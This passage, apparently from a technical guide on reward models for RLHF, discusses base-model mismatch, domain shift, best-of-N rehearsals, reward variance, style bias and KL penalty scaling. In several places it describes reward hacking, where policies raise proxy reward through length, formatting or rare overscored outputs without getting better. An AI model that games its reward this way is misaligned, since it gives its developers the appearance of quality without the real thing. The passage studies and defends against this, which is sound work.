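| Tulu SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu RL | Tulu and Skywork | 64.8 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
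| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
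| Tulu SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

Rows with the same description differ in learning rate, number of passes or random seed. The last two columns average different tests, so their numbers can be compared only within a column.

The nine Tulu-based reward models trained on correctly labeled Tulu comparisons produced policies that performed about equally well, scoring 59.5 to 60.7, although the reward models' own benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. A version of Tulu trained on the same comparisons with DPO scored 60.3.

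The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 selection, but the policies trained with them reached only 54.5 to 56.4, an average gain of 1.5 points. The average gain was 6.0 points with the nine matched reward models and 3.7 with the two Tulu-based reward models trained only on Skywork's comparisons.

The worst reward model in the table scored 6.1 on the benchmark, far below chance, so it ranked bad responses above good ones. PPO then trained the policy towards the bad responses, and the policy's score fell to 38.0.

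### How far the mismatch result can be trusted

The effect of the base model is clearest when everything else is equal. One Llama-based reward model was trained on the same comparisons as two of the Tulu-based ones, with the same learning rate and number of passes. It beat both on the benchmark and in best-of-16 selection, but its policy reached 56.4, while theirs reached 59.5 and 60.3. The prompts and responses in the shared comparisons cannot explain the gap.

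The gap is also larger than the variation between repeated runs. Those two Tulu-based reward models had identical settings, and their policies ended 0.8 points apart. The policies from two Llama-based reward models with identical settings ended 1.3 points apart. Compared with this variation, the evidence against Skywork's comparisons is weaker, because the better of those two policies was only one point below the worst matched one.

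Still, only five of the reward models were mismatched, and all the runs used one policy of one size. The mismatch was also smaller than Malik and colleagues' term "lineage" might suggest, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are both fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. The experiments left out reward models from other families because those split text into different tokens, which complicates PPO.

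These results mainly show smaller gains, not collapse. All five mismatched policies scored above the start at their best checkpoint. Malik and colleagues, like Asghari and colleagues, reported only each policy's best checkpoint, so it is unknown whether the mismatched policies later fell further or faster than the matched ones. The run that ended at 38.0 did collapse, since even its best checkpoint was 16 points below the start.

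The Llama result may have a more mundane explanation, either the scale of the scores or the formatting of the text. When a reward model's scores are close together, the same KL coefficient becomes stricter, as it does with noisy labels. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a coefficient of 0.0325 and the gap remained. This doesn't rule out scale, because the new coefficient was only a third lower and the scales of two reward models can easily differ by more than that. Tulu and Llama Instruct also mark the turns of a conversation differently, and a reward model may score text badly if it is in the wrong format.

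A team with the same problem can check for both by scoring a few hundred responses inside the PPO code and again in a separate script to see whether the scores agree, and by measuring how far the policy moved from the reference policy. The reward signal was probably too weak if the policy stayed close to the reference, and misleading if the policy moved far without improving.

The Skywork result has several possible causes too. Skywork's comparisons included neither the PPO prompts nor the policy's own responses, so the effects of prompt shift and output shift can't be separated. The Skywork set was also less than a third the size of the matched set. The reward models trained on it already did worse than most of the matched ones in best-of-16 selection, where the policy does not change, so part of their weakness was present before PPO changed the policy. Adding the Skywork comparisons to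 the matched set did no harm, since reward models trained on both did as well as any.

### Why best-of-N gave the opposite result

The Llama-based reward models did better than the Tulu-based ones at best-of-16 selection, which used responses from the same policy that PPO then trained. The Llama-based models' errors seem to matter only once the policy moves further from its starting point than best-of-16 selection does, a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats.

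This makes best-of-N results a poor guide to which published reward model will work in PPO. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results was 0.87. A team that only wants to select or filter responses can therefore reasonably use a high-scoring reward model from the benchmark.

Malik and colleagues also found that reward models favor text from their own base model. They collected responses to 977 prompts from eight language models and had each reward model rank the eight responses to each prompt. They used ranks because the scores of different reward models have no common scale. Tulu-based reward models ranked Tulu's responses higher than Llama-based or Qwen-based reward models did, and the other families also favored their own responses. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained when they compared reward models with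 the same training data.

This might help explain the PPO results. A matched reward model gives a small bonus to text in the policy's original style, which would act like a small extra KL penalty, while a mismatched one gives the bonus for drifting towards another model's style. But the experiment measured the preference on fixed responses, not during PPO, so the connection is a guess.

### Larger reward models and more data

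Before these experiments, the main finding was that the choice of reward model hardly mattered. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter policy, against four reward models, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. At each size, one reward model was trained on about 61,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset labeled by GPT-4, and the other on about 260,000 comparisons from six datasets.

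Increasing the size of the reward model trained on UltraFeedback from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the best-of-16 average from 56.9 to 61.1. The average over all the tests for policies trained with PPO rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that gain came from GSM, a set of grade-school math problems, where accuracy went from 53% to 58%. Training the smaller reward model on the larger mixture of comparisons raised its score on the original RewardBench from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it did slightly worse, at 61.6.

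All four reward models started from Tulu 2, the same family as the policy. In later experiments, reward models that shared the policy's base model again produced similar policies, even when their benchmark scores were very different. This did not hold when the base models differed.

Ivison and colleagues' results also suggest that a reward model can learn from responses generated by models other than the policy. UltraFeedback contains responses from 17 language models, but Tulu 2 is not one of them. The policy still gained 5.4 points with the smaller UltraFeedback reward model, which had the right base model and was trained on data that included the PPO prompts.

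They also changed the PPO prompts while keeping the reward models the same, which nearly isolates the effect of prompt shift. When they replaced some of the UltraFeedback prompts with math and coding prompts, the average score fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models. In a smaller test with 20,000 prompts and the 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model, the policy scored lower on GSM after training on math prompts than after training on UltraFeedback prompts. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the GSM training set, accuracy rose from the starting policy's 46% to 62%. Larger reward models seem to work better on prompts outside their training data.

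Reward model size mattered more in a later study, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model against reward models of several sizes. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, gave the best style-corrected results on ArenaHard, a test of difficult user requests. It also gave about 3% higher accuracy than the 7-billion-parameter reward model on AIME25, a math competition. With the small reward model, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer responses. Results on coding differed by less than 1%.

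### Published reward models on other policies

Published reward models can be useful for PPO even when their base model doesn't match the policy's. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained four policies from the InternLM, Llama and Qwen families against five published reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The policy's average score over 20 benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 4.0 points in 18 of the 20 combinations, stayed the same in one, and fell by 0.2 points in the other.

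Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was one of the policies and also the base model of one of the reward models, Skywork-Reward-8B. Training with that reward model raised the policy's score from 47.4 to 49.2. Two reward models from other families raised it to 49.4 and 49.6, so shared lineage was not decisive. Those two were roughly three and nine times larger than Skywork-Reward-8B, however, so their size may have made up for the mismatch. Two InternLM reward models, with 7 and 20 billion parameters, raised the score only to 48.1 and 47.7.

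Some serious losses don't show up in the averages. With the 7-billion-parameter InternLM reward model, the Llama policy's score on general chat tests rose from 15.6 to 25.4, but its coding score fell from 70.7 to 59.2. Its overall average still rose, so a team tracking only the average or the chat tests would have missed the drop in coding.

Dou and colleagues also trained a conventional reward model with 7 billion parameters on 150,000 examples ranked by people. Its training prompts came mainly from the same public datasets as the PPO prompts but did not overlap with them. With this reward model, an InternLM policy's score rose from 56.5 to 59.7. The two published reward models of similar size raised it to 57.8 and 57.9, and one with 27 billion parameters raised it to 58.3. Only the 72-billion-parameter model did better, at 60.5. The gain with the in-domain model was more than double the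 gain with the published models of similar size, but its labels and base model also differed from theirs, so the prompts may explain only part of the difference.

Dou and colleagues' main proposal, POLAR, scores a response by comparing it with a reference answer to the same prompt. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the same policy reached 63.2. Teams could use POLAR if they can get a good reference answer for every prompt. The researchers had other language models write theirs. But POLAR's final training used the same 150,000 examples, so we can't tell from this result how well it works in a domain it wasn't trained on.

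### Accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons

Reward models are less accurate on datasets they weren't trained on, even ones with the same stated purpose. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied reward models trained on a weaker model's labels, but they also trained some on the original labels for comparison. The table gives the accuracy of the comparison models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on three helpfulness datasets.

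| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

In every column, the in-domain reward model is the most accurate. On Anthropic Helpful, it is 22.6 points better than guessing, while the one trained on HelpSteer3 is only 11.0 points better. More training data does not make up for the domain mismatch. Anthropic Helpful has over six times as many training comparisons as HelpSteer3, but on HelpSteer3's test set, the reward model trained on Anthropic Helpful is 11.6 points less accurate than the one trained on HelpSteer3.

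Le and colleagues also ran the experiment with Qwen models and with three harmlessness datasets. Training on a dataset other than the one tested lowered accuracy by 5.2 points on average. Averaging their figures separately gives a loss of 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness, where some transfers improved accuracy. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, a Llama-based reward model trained on the RAIL dataset scored 96.5%, while one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself scored 89.3%. In-domain training is therefore likely, but not certain, to give better accuracy.

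The datasets differ in their prompts, responses and labeling rules all at once. The preferred response averages 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Some of the lost accuracy may come from labelers preferring different things. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model may have transferred well from Reddit posts to news articles because the task was still summarization.

Le and colleagues tested how often reward models trained on the weaker model's labels picked the best of four responses to UltraFeedback prompts. The reward model trained on UltraFeedback did so 53.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the one trained on HelpSteer3 and 44.2% for the one trained on Anthropic Helpful. The study did not include reinforcement learning.

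A published reward model can also have good average accuracy but be weak in some domains. Dou and colleagues gave Skywork-Reward-27B pairs of responses that people had ranked second and third best. It picked the better one 72.4% of the time overall and 75.9% of the time on harmlessness, but only 54.8% on science and technology questions and 56.6% on creative writing, which is not much better than guessing. For a team working in medicine or translation, a general average is probably a poor guide to accuracy on its own prompts.

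### Choosing between the options

Using a published reward model as it is takes the least effort, and it is often good enough for best-of-N selection or filtering. For PPO, the safest candidate is one whose base model is the policy's own starting point, or a close relative of it, and whose training prompts resemble those of the run. Developers usually publish the base model and the source of the prompts. Since the Llama-based reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiments looked best until PPO began, a short trial run is a better guide than a few extra points on a benchmark. The trial should measure each important skill separately.

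If the base model is suitable but the prompts or labeling rules are not, the team can fine-tune the published reward model on a small in-domain set. Results on HelpSteer3 suggest that a modest number of relevant comparisons can help more than many irrelevant ones. Fine-tuning is less promising when the base model is unsuitable, because one Llama-based reward model was trained on the entire Tulu mix and its policy still reached only 56.4.

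Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can also make the reward model worse in other domains. Le and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a penalty for changes in the model's internal representations. With labels from the weaker model, the average shortfall on unfamiliar datasets fell from 6.4 to 5.5 points, and training took about 14% longer. They started from ordinary chat models rather than published reward models, so the method might work less well here. Testing on held-out comparisons from both the old and new domains will show whether fine-tuning has done damage.

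Malik and colleagues recommend reproducing a good reward model's training instead of using the finished model. A team starts from its own supervised model and trains it on the published comparisons with the published settings. This removes the base model mismatch, requires no new labels and takes little computing time. It is probably the best default for PPO when suitable public comparisons exist. The PPO prompts should come from the same sources as the comparisons, as they did in the runs that worked best. A second pass over the data is also worth trying, because it often raised benchmark scores and did not hurt the policies.

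Some recipes cannot be copied in full. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its complete human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

Collecting new comparisons is the most expensive option. It makes sense when no public dataset covers the domain or when the team's preferences differ from those of the public datasets' labelers. The policy should generate the responses, using prompts from the planned run. Lambert also recommends comparisons from the policy or a closely related model, but cites RewardBench 2, which Lambert co-wrote, so the advice is not independent evidence. A model can supply the labels, as GPT-4o did for the Tulu mix. The section "How many comparisons the reward model needs" explains how to tell when there are enough.

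A team that plans to pay for human labels should first get a complete run working with public comparison data. Lambert warns that new data often becomes stale and is wasted if it cannot go straight into a working pipeline. Vendors also book labelers weeks ahead, so a team that is not ready for the first batch cannot always postpone the rest.

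## Testing a reward model before the run

A team can test a reward model, whether downloaded or its own, with far less compute than a PPO run takes. The quickest test is to score it on a public benchmark such as *RewardBench* (2024), a set of comparisons in which one response is worse for a subtle but checkable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact. A benchmark uses other people's prompts and other models' responses, so the checks below mostly use the prompts and the policy of the planned run.

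### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

The team takes several hundred prompts from the reinforcement learning set, leaving out any that the reward model trained on. The starting policy writes two responses to each, and people or a trusted judge mark the better one. The reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better response higher.

With n pairs and an accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 70%, that is about 4.5 points on 400 pairs and 9 points on 100. It helps to compare two reward models on the same pairs, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If they disagree on 80 of 400 pairs, and one is right on 48 of those and the other on 32, the first leads by 4 points. The margin of error on that lead is 4.4 points, so the first model may not be better.

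The result is easier to interpret alongside the reward model's accuracy on its own test set. A large drop from that accuracy suggests prompt shift or output shift. But some drop is normal, because two responses from one policy are often closer in quality than responses from two different models. If labelers also agree less on the new pairs, the pairs are probably just harder.

It is also useful to compare the reward model with a rule that always picks the longer response. This rule matched labelers 62.4% of the time on Stiennon and colleagues' news summaries. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), a similar rule was right only 46% of the time on problems with checkable answers, and 31% on coding. A reward model with 62% accuracy may therefore have learned a lot beyond length, or nothing. Measuring its accuracy separately on pairs where the shorter response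 is better will usually show which is true.

Accuracy also gives a rough idea of how much of a high score is real. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, worked this out by assuming, as in Gao and colleagues' simplest model, that the proxy's only errors are random noise. They solved the equations numerically, but the answer has a simple form. The fraction of a response's lead on the proxy that reflects true quality is

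sin²( π · (accuracy − 0.5) ).

At 75% accuracy, half of the lead is real. At 70% accuracy, the real share is 35%, but with 400 test pairs the margin of error runs from 22% to 48%. The formula also assumes that the pairs are drawn at random and labeled correctly, and it doesn't account for the reward model's larger errors on unusual responses.

The case for using the policy's own responses comes mainly from Razin, Wang and colleagues' *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). They trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, using comparisons between the policy's own responses for some prompts and comparisons from UltraFeedback for the rest. ArmoRM, a published reward model, labeled all the comparisons and served as the gold reward.

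| Reward model | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| Gold reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |
| Gold reward, scores squeezed together | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

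Of the five trained reward models, the one most accurate on UltraFeedback was the least accurate on the policy's responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern of accuracy worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without getting better.

Wen and colleagues got a less clear result. They tested reward models on responses from several language models and checked which test best predicted the outcome of PPO. Tests on the policy's own responses had the highest correlation, 0.65, but tests on the original RewardBench responses reached 0.61, a difference within the noise. For best-of-N, the original responses predicted the outcome better. These results may differ from Razin and colleagues' because Wen and colleagues made their reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, so all of them had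 seen the same kinds of responses. Razin and colleagues' reward models had seen different kinds, as published reward models have.

For best-of-N, accuracy on coding prompts best predicted results on coding, and accuracy on math prompts best predicted results on math. PPO did not show this pattern, but the correlation between accuracy and PPO results weakened steadily as Wen and colleagues rewrote more of the test prompts. PPO results also depended most on pairs of a good and a middling response, probably because PPO moves the policy towards better responses. A team can get such pairs by sampling several responses per prompt and having labelers compare the best ones with average ones. It should keep these pairs separate from the random pairs, since the formula above does not apply to the selected ones.

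### The spread of scores for one prompt

Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, but reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher it is. Suppose a policy has three equally likely responses to a prompt. One reward model scores them 1.00, 0.50 and 0.00, and another scores them 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48. Both models rank the responses in the same order. But the algorithm makes a response more likely in proportion to how far its score is above the average. The best response is 0.50 above the average with the first model and 0.02 above it with the second, so the first update towards that response is 25 times weaker with the second model.

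Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to one prompt. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

This holds for the gold reward as well as the proxy. In the example, the variances differ by a factor of 625, so the minimum times differ by a factor of about 8.5. The proof shows that when variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so a gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly.

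The last two rows of the table show the effect with real models. Both reward models rank every pair correctly, but the one with squeezed scores raised gold reward much more slowly. It also did worse than reward models that ranked only about 60–66% of the policy's pairs correctly. Some of these less accurate models even beat training on the gold reward itself for the first couple of epochs. But with longer training, gold reward under an inaccurate proxy levels off sooner and can fall.

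Across five trained reward models and a perfect one with deliberately squeezed scores, the correlation between reward variance and the increase in gold reward after one epoch was 0.83. Averaging variance with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94. Accuracy alone had a negative correlation, but that result depends heavily on including the perfect model.

Measuring reward variance requires no labels. A team samples 8 or 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts, computes the variance of the reward model's scores for each prompt and averages the results. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so before comparing reward models the team must put their scores on a common scale, for example by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation over all prompts and responses. No published threshold separates good from bad values, so the measure is mainly useful for comparing candidates.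 The team also has to repeat the measurement for each new policy, because a reward model that separates one policy's responses well may separate another's poorly.

If a reward model's scores are all too close together, rescaling them or lowering the KL coefficient fixes the problem. If the model distinguishes well between other models' responses but not between the policy's own, rescaling magnifies its errors too, and training it on comparisons between the policy's responses is a better remedy.

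Low reward variance predicts that a run will barely improve, not that it will collapse. High variance does not guarantee success. Razin and colleagues tried four published reward models on several policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and gold reward did not rise to match.

### Rewording and style

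A reward model may pick the right response because of a feature that happens to correlate with quality in the test data. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) looked for such features by changing the RewardBench comparisons in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. The changes included paraphrases, typos and odder edits, such as adding quotation marks around the text.

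In the math comparisons, every correct solution had its answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one had it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The most accurate of seven conventional reward models lost first place with 18 of the 28 changes. Even when the ranking stayed the same, the scores often changed a lot.

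*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested style more directly. It used a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with Markdown formatting of each right and wrong answer, and compared every right version with every wrong one. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the best overall average, was 89.0% accurate when the right answer had the more elaborate style and 74.7% when the styles matched. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, accuracy fell to 46.6% overall, worse than guessing, and to about 30% on math and code. A policy trained against such a reward model could gain more from formatting than from getting the answer right.

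A small version of both tests needs only the held-out pairs and a language model to rewrite them:

1. Paraphrase both responses in each pair and count how often the reward model changes its choice.
2. Rewrite only the worse response to be longer and better formatted, keeping its mistakes, and measure accuracy again.
3. Compare the average change in score after a paraphrase with the usual spread of scores for one prompt. If the two are similar, the policy can gain as much by rewording as by improving.

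Someone should read a sample of the rewrites, because a language model may correct a mistake while rewriting it.

Wu and colleagues also found a partial remedy in penalizing the reward model during training for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. On ordinary chat comparisons, this cut the average loss of accuracy from 15.3 to 7.9 points, although accuracy on the unchanged comparisons fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. A judge preferred the responses this reward model selected in best-of-64 sampling, but the experiments did not include PPO.

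The clearest link between wrong reasons and collapse comes from generative reward models, which write out an argument before choosing a response. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy against two such models. The two reward models' accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks, and reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy kept improving on tests of chat, science, coding and instruction following when trained against Qwen3-14B, but its average score collapsed when it was trained against RRM-32B.

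Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro check the arguments reward models gave for their correct choices on HelpSteer3. It rejected 59% of the arguments from RRM-32B and 40% of those from Qwen3-14B. In the paper's example, a reward model correctly prefers a kind reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but cites the reply's bullet points as the reason. Training a reward model only to choose correctly can make such bad arguments more common. This training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of correct choices with bad arguments from 40.0% to 46.9%.

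A conventional reward model doesn't produce any reasoning to check, so the closest substitute is testing it on reworded inputs. With a generative reward model, reading the arguments behind 50 correct choices takes little effort and could reveal a problem that doesn't show up in its accuracy.

### A best-of-N rehearsal

Best-of-N sampling lets a team optimize against the reward model without training the policy. The starting policy writes, say, 256 responses to each of 300 prompts, and the reward model scores them all. For N = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, the team draws N responses at random for each prompt and has an independent judge score the one the reward model rated highest. This takes at most 1,500 judgments. If it is practical for the judge to score every response, the weighting formula in "How many comparisons the reward model needs" gives a smoother curve of judge score against N.

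The average proxy reward always rises with N. The question is whether the judge's average rises with it, levels off or turns down. For the horizontal axis, the KL divergence of best-of-N is at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 1.8 nats for N = 16, 3.2 for 64 and 4.5 for 256. Because the prompts are the same at every N, the margin of error for a fall should come from the differences on individual prompts. A dip between 64 and 256 that is smaller than this margin is not a turn.

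Each domain needs its own curve. Frick and colleagues plotted such curves up to N = 32 for many reward models, using problems with checkable answers. Many curves turned downward on a set of Python problems, which was easy to miss in the average over all subjects.

The judge must also be able to detect errors that the reward model misses. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that when human approval is used for both training and evaluation, their failures will be correlated. A judge that shares the reward model's base model or training data has the same problem. Even without it, results can differ between judges. When Wen and colleagues used one of their reward models as gold, gold reward fell very little as N increased. With another as gold, it fell for nearly all the proxies, including some of similar accuracy. If two judges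 disagree about a downturn in reward, someone should read the winning responses.

If true quality starts to fall as best-of-N chooses from more responses, that is strong evidence against using the reward model for PPO, because the starting policy already writes responses that exploit the reward model's errors. A test that shows no such fall is much weaker evidence in the reward model's favor. Frick and colleagues wrote that choosing from 32 responses moves the distribution about as far as PPO does. That is a KL divergence of 2.5 nats, which is realistic for light training, but many runs go much further. Reaching 20 nats with best-of-N would take more than a billion responses per prompt.

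The rehearsal also doesn't cover responses that the starting policy almost never writes. A kind of response with a one-in-a-million probability has about a 0.03% chance of appearing among 256 samples, but PPO can make it common through many small steps. This may be why the Llama-based reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiments did best in best-of-16 selection but poorly in PPO. If the team has policies from earlier reinforcement learning runs, adding their responses to the pool makes the test harder and more realistic.

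### Does benchmark accuracy predict policy quality?

Several studies have trained policies against a range of reward models and compared the results with benchmark scores. The table mixes two kinds of correlation coefficient, so small differences between its values mean little.

| Study | Reward models | Optimization | Accuracy measured on | Correlation with policy quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
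| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-N | RewardBench | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | RewardBench | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Votes by chatbot users | 0.77 |
| Liu and colleagues | 4 | PPO | RewardBench | 0.21 |
| Liu and colleagues | 4 | PPO | RM-Bench | 0.55 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Reinforcement learning | Three benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |

Wen and colleagues used each of their 10 reward models in turn as the gold model. They optimized a policy against each of the others and measured its improvement as a fraction of the improvement from optimizing the gold model directly. Because they flipped different shares of the labels, some reward models were much worse than others, and accuracy easily distinguishes such models. In Lai and colleagues' study, accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged only from about 73% to 76% and was of little use. A team choosing among the top models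 on a leaderboard is also comparing models with similar accuracies.

Frick and colleagues measured quality most directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with preferences from nine popular reward models, then collected 12,190 votes from users who did not know which model they were talking to. A reward model's accuracy on earlier votes from the same site was the best predictor of how its policy scored, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results. Four of the nine policies, including the one trained with the largest reward model (340 billion parameters), scored slightly below the original Llama model, though the differences were within the margin of error. Because the experiment used DPO on a fixed set of responses, it provides little evidence about overoptimization in PPO.

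A reward model's score in its weakest category predicted the outcome better than its average score, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain. The 2025 review *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* also favors leaderboards designed to find shortcomings over ones that average scores.

Leaderboards also rank reward models differently. *Think Twice* (2025) lists Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B at 93.8 on RewardBench and InternLM2-7B-Reward at 87.6. On another benchmark, RMB, the Skywork model scored 60.2 and the InternLM model 67.1. In Frick and colleagues' study, users preferred the policy trained with the InternLM model.

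A benchmark that matches the task can predict policy quality much better than a general one. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained Tulu 3 8B SFT against 17 reward models with GRPO, a relative of PPO. Accuracy on the paper's own cultural benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in policy quality, compared with less than 10% for accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark.

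Some claims of this kind rest on very few reward models. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe their benchmark of individual users' preferences as a faithful predictor of policy quality. Across six reward models, its rank correlation with policy quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. These correlations were higher than those of the alternatives, but with only six models, a rank correlation below about 0.89 is not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues' correlation of 0.55 is also uncertain (p = 0.07).

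Lai and colleagues found correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 when they counted a choice as correct only if the argument behind it was also sound. These are the strongest correlations for any benchmark measure here, but they come from seven reward models, two of which the team had trained to do well on that measure.

### Why a low error rate is not a guarantee

Wen and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Fluri and colleagues whose title states that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the gold reward lost by optimizing the proxy instead of the gold reward. For example, suppose a reward model scores one kind of response 5 points too high and scores every other response correctly. If that kind makes up one in 1,000 responses, about 0.2% of random pairs include one, so accuracy is at least 99.8% and the average error is 0.005 points. If a policy learns to write only that kind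 of response, the reward model's average error on its responses is 5 points.

The missing condition is coverage, meaning that the test data must include the responses the policy will write, at reasonable rates. If training makes no response more than C times as likely as it was in the test data, then

average error on the policy's responses ≤ C × average error on the test data.

In the example, C is 1,000. For a response that never appears in the test data, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

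More test pairs give a more precise estimate of the average error but do not reduce C. Testing on responses from later policies reduces C, as does keeping the policy near the responses already tested. If all responses in the example have the same true quality, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective produces the overrated kind 96% of the time at a KL coefficient of 0.5 and 13% of the time at a coefficient of 1.

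## Setting the KL penalty

Doubling the KL coefficient, β, makes such a large difference in that example because β sits inside an exponential.

### What β does to an error

For a single prompt, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving the formula for r(y) and putting the result into the training objective shows why:

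E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, so π* is the best possible policy. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence.

Suppose two responses are equally good, but the reward model scores one of them a point too high. In the optimal policy, this error multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e^20, or about 490 million, at β = 0.05, and by e^5, or about 148, at β = 0.2. If the reference policy produces the overscored response once in a billion samples, and every other response gets the same correct score, the optimal policy produces it 33% of the time at β = 0.05 and about once in 7 million samples at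 β = 0.2.

Real runs usually stop before they reach this optimum. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) compared PPO with an estimate of the optimal policy, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. After 2 million training samples, PPO was well short of the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. A β that looks safe in a short trial may therefore be too low for a long run.

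With no penalty, the optimal policy always writes the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward were perfect. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to rate only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### Putting rewards on a known scale

The optimal policy depends on r and β only through r/β. If every score doubles, β must double too, or the penalty becomes half as strict. A published value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards. Suppose a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and β is 0.05. If the scores are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, β must be 0.1 to give the same optimal policy, and if they are rescaled to a standard deviation of 4, it must be 0.4.

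Ziegler and colleagues solved this by normalizing the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's responses. A team can do the same by sampling responses to about 1,000 prompts from the run, computing the mean m and standard deviation s of their scores, and training on (r − m)/s. It should then keep m and s fixed, because recomputing s during the run would change the strength of the penalty even if β stayed the same.

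Subtracting the mean from the scores doesn't change the optimal policy unless some outputs get a fixed reward instead. Ziegler and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to summaries without a line break in the right place. This is a moderate penalty if scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, but if they average −6, it strongly favors the badly formatted summaries.

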